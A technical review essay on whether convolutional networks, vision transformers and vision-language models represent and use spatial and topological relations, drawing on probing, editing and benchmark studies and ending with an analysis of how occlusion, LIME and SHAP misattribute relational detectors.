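The arrangement of an object's parts is more likely to matter for naming it in a photograph than whether a dot lies inside a curve. In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) asked whether learning to classify objects makes a network especially sensitive to this arrangement, as people are.

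Their experiments distinguish between relational and coordinate changes. In a drawing of a post with a short bar attached to its side, sliding the bar up a little changes its coordinates but leaves it attached to the side of the post. Sliding it by the same amount past the top end changes how the two parts are related. The researchers compared the network's activity for the original drawing with its activity for each altered version.

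The number of relational changes best predicted how people responded, while the networks were equally sensitive to all changes. Malhotra and colleagues then trained networks on objects that could be told apart only by a relation. This training did not make the networks more sensitive to relations in general.

Newer networks behave similarly. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 30 psychological experiments for testing networks. In the March 2026 version, the researchers tried nine of the experiments on 15 networks, including recent convolutional designs and transformers. None of the results showed a human-like sensitivity to relational changes, even though the researchers reported the layer of each network with the largest difference between conditions.

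The networks were equally sensitive to relational and coordinate changes. Their activity did change when a relation changed, so a probe might be able to detect it. This equal sensitivity is expected if filters encode parts at particular offsets, because such filters respond to displacement whether or not it alters a relation.

*Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (Jarvers and Neumann, 2023) reviews many other experiments on how networks classify altered shapes. In one, Baker and Elder cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, mirrored the upper half and rejoined the pieces. People recognised fewer of the resulting "Frankenstein" silhouettes, but networks, including transformers and a ResNet trained to rely more on shape, did as well as before. In another, Baker, Lu and colleagues trained networks to tell circles from squares, then tested them on squares built from small curved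 segments, which the networks classified as circles.

Jarvers and Neumann point out a weakness in both experiments, which is that a network might use overall shape in photographs but still rely on local contours in unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The mirrored silhouettes have another problem, since mirroring half of a symmetrical silhouette changes nothing.

Networks may also prefer easier cues even when they can use shape. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, trained people and networks on artificial objects that could be sorted either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one patch. People mostly learned the shape and overlooked the other feature, while the networks relied on it. Yet when the researchers removed that feature, the networks still did better than chance, so they had also learned something about shape.

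### Scrambling features inside the network

If networks choose the easiest cue, they should rely on arrangement only when the images contain no easier cue. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck tested this in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022), using three sets of images: 75,471 black-and-white sketches, 37,322 photographs of animals, and ImageNet.

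Shuffling blocks of an image damages the parts as well as their arrangement, because the cuts run through the parts and create new edges. Farahat and colleagues therefore shuffled feature maps instead. They trained a base network whose last units had receptive fields 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide. They then froze it, removed its pooling and classification layers, and trained a second network on its feature maps. To scramble the maps, they moved all the feature values at one cell together to another cell, which changed the position of each local feature but left the feature itself intact.

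The second network came in three versions:

- **Ordered:** 3 × 3 filters received the feature maps unchanged and combined features from across the whole image.
- **Scrambled:** the filters were the same, but the cells were in a shuffled order that stayed fixed throughout training.
- **Depth only:** 1 × 1 filters added layers without combining features from different places.

On sketches, the ordered version greatly outperformed base networks with small receptive fields. The scrambled version outperformed them by less, and the depth-only version only slightly. So the improvement came mainly from combining features according to their positions, with little from extra depth. The fixed shuffle in the scrambled version can be undone, so it destroys no information, but features from neighbouring places no longer fall under the same 3 × 3 filter. On animals and ImageNet, the ordered version brought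 only a small improvement and the scrambled version none.

Farahat and colleagues also trained second networks on ordered maps and scrambled the maps only during testing. Accuracy fell most on sketches, less on ImageNet and least on animals. Part of the fall could have occurred because the scrambled maps were unlike anything in the networks' training. But swapping features only between neighbouring cells reduced accuracy much less, which suggests that the wider arrangement mattered.

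Scrambling affected some ImageNet classes much more than others. For each class, the researchers divided the F1 score after scrambling by the F1 score before, a measure that penalises both missed images and false alarms. With a receptive field of 11 pixels, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. The least affected classes included zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed, which have distinctive textures, and the most affected included water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. In the animal photographs, the lowest ratio was 0.61.

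These experiments show that a convolutional network's output can depend on how distant features are arranged, and that whether it does depends on what the network has to classify. This may not hold for an ordinary ImageNet network, because the base networks in the experiments had artificially small receptive fields. With wider fields, scrambling did less harm, since the base network had already combined small features into larger ones that identified the object on their own. Widening the field beyond 47 pixels, about 4% of the image's area, made little further difference, even for sketches.

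A cropping experiment by Farahat and colleagues supported the same conclusion. They repeatedly cropped each image to 75% of its width and height for as long as the network still named it correctly. Networks with wide receptive fields could recognize smaller crops than networks with narrow ones. For a zebra, the face or some stripes could be enough. They concluded that the networks learn arrangements up to an intermediate scale, and found no evidence that the networks capture an object's global shape.

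### Object anagrams in newer models

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, built images that can't be identified from their parts alone. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. The test had 72 pairs of images covering nine animals. A model scored a point only if it named both images in a pair correctly, so guessing would score about 1.2%. A model that used only which pieces were present would give both images the same name and score zero.

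The researchers tested 86 models. These five show the range:

| Model | Type and training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | convolutional, labelled photographs | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional, labelled photographs | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer, labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | transformer, images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | transformer, images with text | 77.8% |

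ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right, while guessing would yield about one, so its output depends on arrangement to some extent. Scoring by pairs makes the models look further apart than they are on single images. If getting one image of a pair right were independent of getting the other right, a pair score of 16.7% would correspond to about 41% of single images correct, and 77.8% to about 88%.

Training made a larger difference than architecture. The ordinary ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP version are transformers of the same size with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%), but the SigLIP version got more than three times as many pairs right. Training on photographs with altered textures hardly improved performance on anagrams, although it is known to make networks favour shape when shape and texture conflict.

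Doshi and colleagues also followed the effect of arrangement from layer to layer by comparing images that shared pieces but showed different animals with images that showed the same animal in different pieces. In ResNet-50, shared pieces made images more similar all the way to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained on images and text, shared pieces had the stronger effect in the early layers, but images of the same animal became more similar after the midpoint, and sharing pieces made no difference by the end.

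Transformers use attention to pass information between different parts of an image. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2 so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away. Doing this in the middle layers sharply reduced the anagram score. The opposite restriction, which blocked nearby patches, had little effect. The model therefore needs information from more than two steps away. But two steps are only 28 pixels and a puzzle piece is 64 pixels wide, so some of that information could come from within the same piece, and the experiment doesn't isolate comparisons between pieces.

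Rearranging the pieces also creates new contours where they meet, and a model might recognise an animal from those. The three BagNets got only one, two and four pairs right, so contours that fit in a 33-pixel patch are not enough. Larger contours might be enough, and a model that used them would be relying on the intermediate-sized arrangements that Farahat and colleagues describe.

### Why the studies disagree

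Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Jarvers and Neumann describe an experiment by Hermann and colleagues on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet usually classify such images by texture, yet probes on the late layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 decoded both shape and texture with high accuracy. A study of a network's answers would therefore suggest that shape information had been lost, while a study of its late layers would find it still there.

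The results also depend on which layer researchers examine. Jarvers and Neumann compared how networks responded to natural images and to silhouettes with degraded local or global shape. Purely feedforward networks could not integrate shape globally. Networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers) or recurrent connections were weakly selective for global shape in their middle layers, but lost this selectivity in later ones. That seems to conflict with the rise towards the last layer that Upadhyay and colleagues found in ResNet-18. But similarity in early layers depends heavily on which pixels two images share, so an odd image can become easier to pick out in later layers simply because pixel position matters less, even if the network represents the relation no better.

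Differences between tasks explain more of the results. A network can recognise a zebra by its stripes, so scrambling the photograph hardly affects its accuracy, but a sketch has no texture for it to use. Tests on ordinary photographs therefore underestimate what networks can do with arrangement, while retraining them on a relation can lead to overestimates. ResNet-50 scored 99.8% on dots and curves after every layer was retrained, so the score isn't evidence that it had learned containment from photographs. Its results on new curves suggest that it hadn't learned a general rule even after retraining.

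The form of the last layers seems to matter less. AlexNet and VGG flatten their last feature maps into one long list for fully connected layers, while ResNets use global average pooling. Baker and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's fully connected layers may help it relate distant features, because it reached 82.2% on judging whether two shapes were the same, while ResNet-50 reached only 56.0% even after longer training. But ResNet-50 did much better than AlexNet on containment. When Hermann and colleagues probed AlexNet, shape became harder to decode with each fully connected layer, so flattening does not guarantee that spatial information survives. All the networks that Farahat and colleagues trained ended in global average pooling, yet some depended strongly on arrangement, presumably because earlier filters had already encoded it as a feature.

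Most of these experiments concern metric or directional arrangement. Putting a wolf's pieces in the wrong places makes it unrecognisable, but so does stretching its outline far enough, even though stretching preserves every topological relation. Good anagram scores therefore don't imply that a model represents containment or connectedness. Direct evidence on those relations in networks trained on photographs is much more limited, consisting mainly of four odd-one-out items and a probe on AlexNet.

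## Transformers and vision-language models: relations that are present but not used

Most large models that answer questions about images contain a transformer. The anagram scores suggest that some transformers are more sensitive to arrangement than ResNet-50, but they don't show how a transformer computes a relation or whether a relation encoded inside the model affects its answer. Several research groups have studied these questions by reading and editing the models' internal activity. Some found relations that a probe could decode but that had little effect on the answers.

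### Patches, position codes and attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. The network turns the pixels of each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a position code, which is a second list of numbers that is different for each place in the grid.

In each layer, attention moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token i by learned weights to get three new lists: a query q<sub>i</sub>, a key k<sub>i</sub> and a value v<sub>i</sub>. Token i then receives a weighted average of all the values, in which the weight on token j is

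a<sub>ij</sub> = exp(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> / √d) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>m</sub> / √d)

where d is the length of a query. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

The attention formula has no term for distance or adjacency. Without position codes, shuffling the patches would only shuffle the outputs, so the network couldn't tell a ring from the same patches scattered over the page. With position codes, training can produce a head whose query at each position matches the key of the position directly to the left. Such a head acts like one cell in a convolutional filter, and nine heads can cover a 3 × 3 block. A transformer must learn from examples the neighbourhoods that are built into a convolutional network.

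An attention head can connect any two patches from the first layer on, while convolutional layers widen their reach only gradually. But even if the dot's patch can draw on every patch of the ring, the network still needs a way to work out whether the ink closes around the dot.

### Two stages in same-different judgments

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) examines how vision transformers judge whether two objects are the same. Sameness is not a topological relation, but the study shows in unusual detail how a network can compute a relation and use it.

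In the first task, each image contained two small objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the model had to determine whether they matched in both shape and colour. In the second, each image contained two pairs of objects. The correct answer was "same" if both pairs matched or neither did, so the model had to work out two relations and then compare them. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained transformers on 6,400 images per task.

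Lepori and colleagues looked most closely at CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. In the first half of its 12 layers, attention mostly connected patches of the same object. Around layer 6 (counting from 0), it switched to connecting each object with the rest of the image. In the second task, attention peaked first between the two objects in each pair, then between the pairs. They call the two halves a perceptual stage and a relational stage.

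Attention patterns show where information could flow but not what the model does with it, so the researchers also edited the model's activity. They looked for a part of each object's activity that carried only its colour. If two objects differed only in colour, copying in a matching colour from another image should change the answer from "different" to "same". In the early layers it did, and the same method worked for shape. From layer 5 on, these edits did no better than chance.

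They then inserted made-up codes for colours and shapes into the model to test how general its comparison was. The comparison worked best when the codes were sums of real ones, less well when they were halfway between real ones, and not at all when they were random numbers. The model had therefore not simply memorised pairs of objects, but its comparison only worked for codes resembling familiar ones.

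The third edit changed the relation itself. For the second task, the researchers trained a linear probe to read from each pair's tokens whether the pair matched. The probe was close to perfect from about layer 5 onwards. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair at layer 5 reliably made the model treat the pair as different. In deeper layers the probe could still read the relation, but the same edit failed, so the output had stopped depending on those tokens. The model may have moved the relevant information elsewhere by then, since after layer 6 nearly all attention from the objects went to background patches.

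The researchers also tested the models trained on the first task on photorealistic scenes of objects on a table, without further training. Guessing would score 50% on every test in this table:

| Pretraining | Pretraining images | Two objects | Two pairs | Photorealistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
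| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| Masked autoencoding | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | none | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

Only CLIP generalised to the photorealistic scenes. DINOv2 showed the same two stages of attention on them but performed at chance, so the two stages are not enough for generalisation. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data explains which models develop the stages. But CLIP was also trained on captions, and six models are too few to separate the effect of captions from that of the amount of data.

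Transformers without pretraining did better when the researchers added terms to the training objective. One term encouraged the model to represent shape and colour in separate parts of its activity, and the other encouraged attention to follow the two stages. When models were trained on only 32 combinations of shape and colour, either term raised accuracy on the first task from 76.5% to about 94%. The second task needed both terms, which together raised accuracy from 50.1% to 94.1%, though accuracy on new combinations reached only 77.4%.

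### Edges and paths in diagrams

A vision-language model joins a vision encoder, usually a transformer, to a language model. A small adapter converts the encoder's output into image tokens, which the language model processes along with the question. A relation could be missing from the encoder's output, or it could reach the language model and still not affect the answer.

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Nodes Are Early, Edges Are Late*, looked for relations at each of these points in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. Their paper, first posted in March 2026, uses drawings of five lettered nodes joined by arrows, and a set of flowcharts. The model's answers were good on nodes and poor on some relations:

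| Question | Chance | Drawings | Flowcharts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is node A? | 12.5% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| What colour is the edge between A and B? | 12.5% | 80.6% | 78.6% |
| Is there an edge between A and B? | 50% | 81.2% | 53.0% |
| Which way does the edge point? | 50% | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| Is there a path from A to B? | 50% | 55.9% | 50.0% |

A second table in the paper has different scores for the drawings, but the last two questions are again near chance, at 49.3% and 58.3%. The path question comes closest to testing connectedness. A and B never shared an edge, and the model had to find a route through exactly one other node.

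The researchers trained linear probes on single image patches and single words, at every layer. In a pilot, some probes reached 100% accuracy by outputting whatever colour was in their patch, regardless of whether the patch belonged to node A. To prevent this, they added training diagrams without node A, labelled "absent".

In the vision encoder, node colour and shape became easier to decode with depth, mainly from patches near the node. Edges stayed harder to decode, even in the last layers. Inside the language model, the image tokens changed little at first, and by the final layer probes could barely read the edges from them. But for most questions, probe accuracy rose sharply at the words that named the nodes or the edge, which suggests that the language model gathers the information once the question specifies what to look for. Accuracy hardly rose for questions about paths.

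On the flowcharts, probes on the encoder scored above chance for every question, including the two that the model answered with exactly 50% accuracy. Yoshida and colleagues take this as evidence of a gap between what the model encodes and what it answers. But each layer's score comes from its best position, and the best of many positions can beat 50% by luck. On 200 images, the accuracy of a probe that guesses between two answers has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The evidence for a hidden signal is weakest for paths, where even the words of the question helped little.

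They also tested whether the model used the information the probes detected. They overwrote the activity at positions where a probe beat chance, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from overwriting the same number of random positions. In a late encoder layer, this lowered accuracy on node shape by 55.7 points more than the random edits did, and on edge colour by 32.9. For edge direction the difference was 0.6 points, which is uninformative because the answers were already near chance. Inserting a strong signal for one direction, as Lepori and colleagues did for "different", would be a better test of whether the model can use information about direction.

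A class project at ETH Zurich, posted in August 2026, found the reverse mismatch. Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, showed Qwen3-VL-4B images of two to five coloured shapes, some joined by arrows. On multiple-choice questions about recognition, it got 80.6% right for shape, 96.7% for counting, 96.8% for colour and 99.5% for shape and colour together. The questions about relations gave much more varied results:

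| Question | Accuracy | What a probe could decode |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects are connected? | 51.2% | decoded comparatively well |
| Where does this arrow point? | 92.1% | close to chance |
| Where is one shape relative to another? | 61.8% | weak |

The model answered the question about arrow direction well, so it must have had information that the probe missed. Geetha and colleagues trained their probes on attention maps averaged over heads, which show where information flows but not the information itself. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a relation is absent.

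The high score for arrow direction also shows that near-chance answers on the lettered diagrams don't reflect a general inability to read arrows. Geetha and colleagues name both shapes in their question and state that an arrow joins them, so the model has less to find. They conclude that such models don't truly understand visual relations, but their results support only the narrower claim that accuracy depends heavily on how much information the question contains.

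### When two objects together mean danger

A model can also use a relation and still give the wrong answer because something else influences the answer more. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, November 2026) tested this with photographs of building sites. Each of 355 image pairs showed the same scene with the same worker pasted in, once near an excavator and once far from it. The study asked two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, whether the excavator might strike the worker.

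Probes could decode near and far, which are metric relations, from both models. Given a random near image and a random far image, the probe ranked them correctly with probability 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. The models' own hazard scores were higher for the near image in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. Yet Qwen classified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL classified all of them as hazardous.

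Zhou explains this by splitting the hazard score into parts:

S = b + Δr + ε

Here r is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if the worker is far, b is the average score of far scenes, Δ is the average effect of moving the worker close, and ε is the remaining variation. The model outputs "hazard" if S is above zero. If b is 2, Δ is 1 and ε is negligible, near scenes score 3 and far scenes score 2, so the model ranks every pair correctly but labels every scene hazardous.

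Most of the offset came from the worker and the excavator appearing together. Removing the worker lowered Qwen's rate of hazard warnings to 11%. Compared with moving the worker from far to near, adding a worker anywhere in the scene raised the score 2.4 times as much in Qwen and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. Editing attention heads or individual units did not remove the bias. Combining Qwen's decision with the relation decoded from its activity helped more. In that test, it raised the share of far scenes correctly called safe from 36% to 58% without missing more hazards.

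So distance did affect the models' scores, but usually too little to change the answer. A model whose output ignores a relation altogether fails differently, and a probe alone can't distinguish the two failures.

### What a probe adds to the picture

Zhou chose the near and far positions by measuring the distance between the worker and the excavator in the image, so those measurements alone are enough to tell near from far almost perfectly. The probes show that the models retained this information, but not that the models computed anything beyond the positions of two objects.

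In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) measured how much difference this can make. The November 2026 benchmark contains rendered scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on flat ground, with true-or-false statements about five relations, including which object is taller and whether two objects touch. For each relation, Dan identified a simple cue in the 2D image, such as whether two silhouettes touch, and balanced the scenes so that the cue gave the right answer exactly half the time.

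One experiment used statements for which the cue was misleading, excluding those about which object was closer. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 51.0% of them correctly, while a probe on its activity at the point where it answers got 65.8%. A classifier given only measurements of the objects in the picture, with no access to the model, got 65.2%, so the probe's higher score does not show that the model's activity contains information about the relation that its answers don't use.

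The result for depth was similar. A linear probe on the model's activity explained 93% of the variation in the objects' distance. This was better than linear regression on the picture measurements, which explained 87%, but not better than a more flexible method applied to the same measurements, which explained 95%.

Dan also swapped the depth signals of two objects inside the 4B model and a larger version. Even at four times their natural strength, these edits changed only 6.7% to 8.8% of answers, compared with 2.1% to 2.9% for random edits, so the answers depended on these signals only weakly.

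The same caution applies to topological relations, since the pixels of a drawing already determine whether a dot is inside a ring. A probe's score therefore means little without the score of a similar probe on the image itself. Islam and colleagues included that baseline for absolute position, but Yoshida and colleagues reported none for whole diagrams.

### Touching

Most evidence on topological relations in the largest commercial models comes from their answers, because outside researchers can't read their internal activity. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) asked models whether two large filled circles touched or overlapped. Mean accuracy was 86.7%, and the models did worst when the circles just touched or had a small gap between them. GPT-4o made mistakes even when the gap was as wide as a circle's radius. The test collection, BlindTest, also covers containment and connectedness.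 *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes BlindTest tasks in which models must name the letter inside a red circle and follow a coloured line on a subway map.

*CueClash* provides newer results for touching in three-dimensional scenes. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, were 13 to 50 percentage points more accurate on touching when the silhouettes gave the right answer than when they were misleading. In the misleading scenes where the objects did touch, a third object hid the point of contact. Opus 5.5 got only 10% of these hidden contacts right, but the picture may not always contain enough information to decide. Given the objects' coordinates and an exact definition of each relation, all three models answered at least 99% of the statements correctly, so they could apply the relations but had difficulty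 getting the layout from the picture.

### Containment and connectedness

Containment is still difficult for models in plain drawings with nothing hidden. *CurveBench* (Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) shows models drawings of closed curves that never cross and asks for the full nesting structure as a tree. The root is the area outside all the curves, and the parent of each curve's region is the region immediately around it. For two curves, the tree is a chain if one is inside the other and a fork if they are side by side.

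In the paper, from May 2026 and revised in November, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 71.1% of trees right on simple drawings and 28.7% on hard ones, which include mazes and crowded pages. GPT-5.4 got 30.6% and 10.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 29.4% and 7.0%. One misplaced curve makes the whole tree wrong, so these figures understate how often the models judge a single containment correctly. Miscounting was also part of the problem, since Gemini got the number of regions right in only 44.5% of the hard drawings. Training the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on simple drawings raised its score from 21.7% to 31.7% on new simple drawings, but only from 7.9% to 9.0% on hard ones.

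The most recent scores come from Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MindTopo*, published in September 2026 and revised in November. In one task, the model must list every sheep inside a fence, and in another, every marked point in a maze that connects to a target. Others ask how many holes go through a solid object, or whether a loop of rope is knotted. Each score below covers 300 questions:

| Model | Sheep in a fence | Holes | Flat maze | Knots |
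|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.7% | 27.3% | 8.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.3% | 26.3% | 33.0% | 25.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.3% | 33.3% | 70.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% | 20.7% | 10.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 42.3% | 25.3% | 1.0% | 31.7% |
| Random answers | 5.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 14.0% |

Across the three OpenAI models, accuracy improved much faster on connectedness in mazes than on containment. On the easier half of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra matched people on flat mazes but was far behind them on sheep and holes. A sheep question again counts as correct only if every sheep is placed correctly, so with five sheep and independent errors, a score of 35% would mean that the model placed about 81% of individual sheep correctly. Scores also depend heavily on difficulty, since GPT-5.6-Sol got 78.3% of the sheep questions right in an earlier, larger set.

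An earlier study, *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, November 2025), tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could sort abstract patterns into three topological classes. Even on the coarsest patterns, a grid of 29 × 29 cells, accuracy ranged from 12% to 33%, no better than guessing. Stronger models in the same family tended to do worse, and Zhou and colleagues inferred that scaling up models would not be enough and might make the problem worse. GPT-6 Astra's maze scores make that conclusion unlikely to hold in general, although nobody has reported its score on the same patterns.

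In *MindTopo*, Ge and colleagues attributed 58.9% of a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on questions of this kind to misreading the picture and 21.1% to not following the instructions, so not every wrong answer is a failure of topological reasoning. Drawing can help with misreading. In a separate test with 105 cases per task, GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 68.6% on sheep and from 22.2% to 61.9% on flat mazes when an image generator drew the predicted next state at each step.

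Training on the task itself produced a less general improvement. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on easy examples, and its accuracy on sheep rose from 9.4% to 58.2%. A version trained by reinforcement learning on four other tasks, including mazes and knots, scored 8.9% on sheep. Accuracy on flat mazes never rose above 14.1% in any version. Ge and colleagues suspect that the model learned recurring visual patterns, such as the layer of fence around a sheep, which do not help with tracing a connection across the whole picture.

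## How hiding parts of an image breaks the relation being explained

Unlike probing or editing, occlusion, LIME and SHAP need only a model's output, not its internal activity, so they work on any network that returns a score. All three rate the parts of an image by hiding them, which works well if each part contributes separately. But if the image shows a dot inside a ring, hiding one piece of the ring opens it, and the dot is no longer enclosed. The output then changes because the relation is gone, and the method attributes the whole change to the hidden piece.

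### Occlusion

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes more than twenty explanation methods in a common notation. Let D be the set of all superpixels in the image and d their number. For any subset S of D, u(S) is the network's output when only the superpixels in S are visible and a fill covers the rest. The methods differ in what they use as fill, which output they record and how they summarise u.

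Occlusion has the simplest summary. It hides one superpixel at a time and records how far the output falls:

a<sub>i</sub> = u(D) − u(D without i)

This takes d + 1 runs of the network. In the original version, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether the network recognised the object or only its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

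### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to approximate any classifier near one particular input with a simpler model. The image version of the software works like this:

1. Divide the image into d superpixels.
2. Flip a fair coin for each superpixel to decide whether it stays visible. Write z<sub>j</sub> = 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is held out.
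3. Paint the fill over the held-out superpixels, run the network on the result and record the output y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 1,000 samples, and give each sample a weight π that is larger the more of the image is visible.
5. Fit a linear model to the samples by choosing the β's that minimise

   Σ π (y − β<sub>0</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> β<sub>j</sub>z<sub>j</sub>)² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> β<sub>j</sub>²

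   where the first sum runs over the samples and the last term, a small penalty, keeps the β's from growing too large.
6. Report β<sub>j</sub> as the score of superpixel j, and highlight the superpixels with the highest positive scores (five by default).

The weights are supposed to make the explanation local, but the default setting is mild. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, show that a sample's weight depends only on t, the share of superpixels held out:

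π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

The kernel width ν is 0.25 by default. When half the superpixels are hidden, 1 − √½ is about 0.293, so the exponent is −0.293² / 0.125 = −0.686 and the weight is about 0.50. The weight is 0.87 when a quarter are hidden and 0.14 when three quarters are.

Coin flips also produce very few samples close to the original image. With 100 superpixels, 40 to 60 are usually hidden, so most weights lie between 0.34 and 0.67. After weighting, each superpixel is visible 50.8% of the time instead of 50%. A narrower kernel would not help much, because it can only reweight existing samples, and 100 coin flips almost never hide fewer than 30 superpixels.

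### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows its scores from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine starting with every superpixel hidden and uncovering them one by one in random order. The Shapley value of superpixel i is the average change in the output at the moment when i appears. As a formula:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [u(S with i) − u(S)]

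The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of superpixels in S. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the superpixels in S appear before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for Shapley values because, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only they have three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output with everything hidden. Missingness means that features absent from the input get a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is visible, that feature's score does not fall.

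The exact formula needs the output for every one of the 2<sup>d</sup> subsets, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 superpixels. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to a sample of subsets, as LIME does, but with different weights. A subset S gets the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|))

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. For the full image and the fully hidden one, the weight is infinite, which forces the linear model to be exactly right on both.

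### A ring in seven pieces and a dot

Suppose a detector outputs 1 when a dot lies inside a closed ring and 0 otherwise. The image has 100 superpixels, of which seven cover the ring, one covers the dot and 92 are blank paper. Hidden superpixels are replaced with white, so hiding any of the seven ring pieces leaves a gap in the ring, and hiding the dot's superpixel removes the dot. The detector outputs 1 if all eight are visible and 0 otherwise.

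| Method | Dot | Each ring piece | Each blank patch | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Shapley values | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, wide kernel | 1/128 | 1/128 | 0 | 1/16 |

Hiding any one of the eight lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an occlusion score equal to the whole output. Together, the scores add up to eight times the output.

The output changes only when the last of the eight superpixels appears. In a random order, each superpixel is equally likely to come last, so each has a Shapley value of 1/8.

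The LIME figure comes from Garreau and Mardaoui. They show that as the number of samples grows, LIME's scores settle on fixed values, and they give an exact formula for these. If the kernel is very wide, so that all samples count equally, the formula reduces to

β<sub>j</sub> = 2 (E[f | z<sub>j</sub> = 1] − E[f])

where E[f] is the average output over all samples and E[f | z<sub>j</sub> = 1] is the average over samples in which superpixel j is visible. All eight superpixels are visible with probability 1/2<sup>8</sup> = 1/256, or 1/128 if one of them is already known to be visible. The score is therefore 2 × (1/128 − 1/256) = 1/128. Knowing that a blank patch is visible doesn't change the average, so it gets 0.

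In general, when p superpixels must all be visible, each gets 1/2<sup>p−1</sup>, which matches Garreau and Mardaoui's result for shape detectors. The default kernel changes this value little. With 100 superpixels, their exact formula gives about 0.0087 for each of the eight, compared with 0.0078 for the wide kernel.

*Explaining by Removing* describes two other summaries, which show how much the choice of summary matters. One uncovers a single superpixel in a fully hidden image, the reverse of occlusion. It gives all eight superpixels a score of 0, because no single piece produces the relation. The other, used by RISE, another sampling method, is the average output over samples in which a superpixel is visible. This average is 1/128 for the dot and the ring pieces but 1/256 for blank paper, so blank paper appears half as important as the ring.

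### Four samples out of a thousand

The values for LIME assume very many samples. LIME uses 1,000 by default, and according to its documentation, the first is the unaltered image. Of the other 999, an average of 3.9 contain the whole ring and the dot. In about 2% of runs, none of the 999 does.

So a typical run gives LIME five positive examples, the original and four random samples, and the scores depend on which superpixels are visible in all five. The dot and the ring pieces always are. Each of the 92 blank patches has a 1 in 16 chance of being visible in all four random samples, so on average about six of them are visible every time the output is 1 and get roughly the same score as the ring. If the software highlights five superpixels, it selects them from about fourteen near-equal candidates, about six of which are blank. Even with perfect scores, five superpixels would be too few to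 show the closed ring, which is made of seven.

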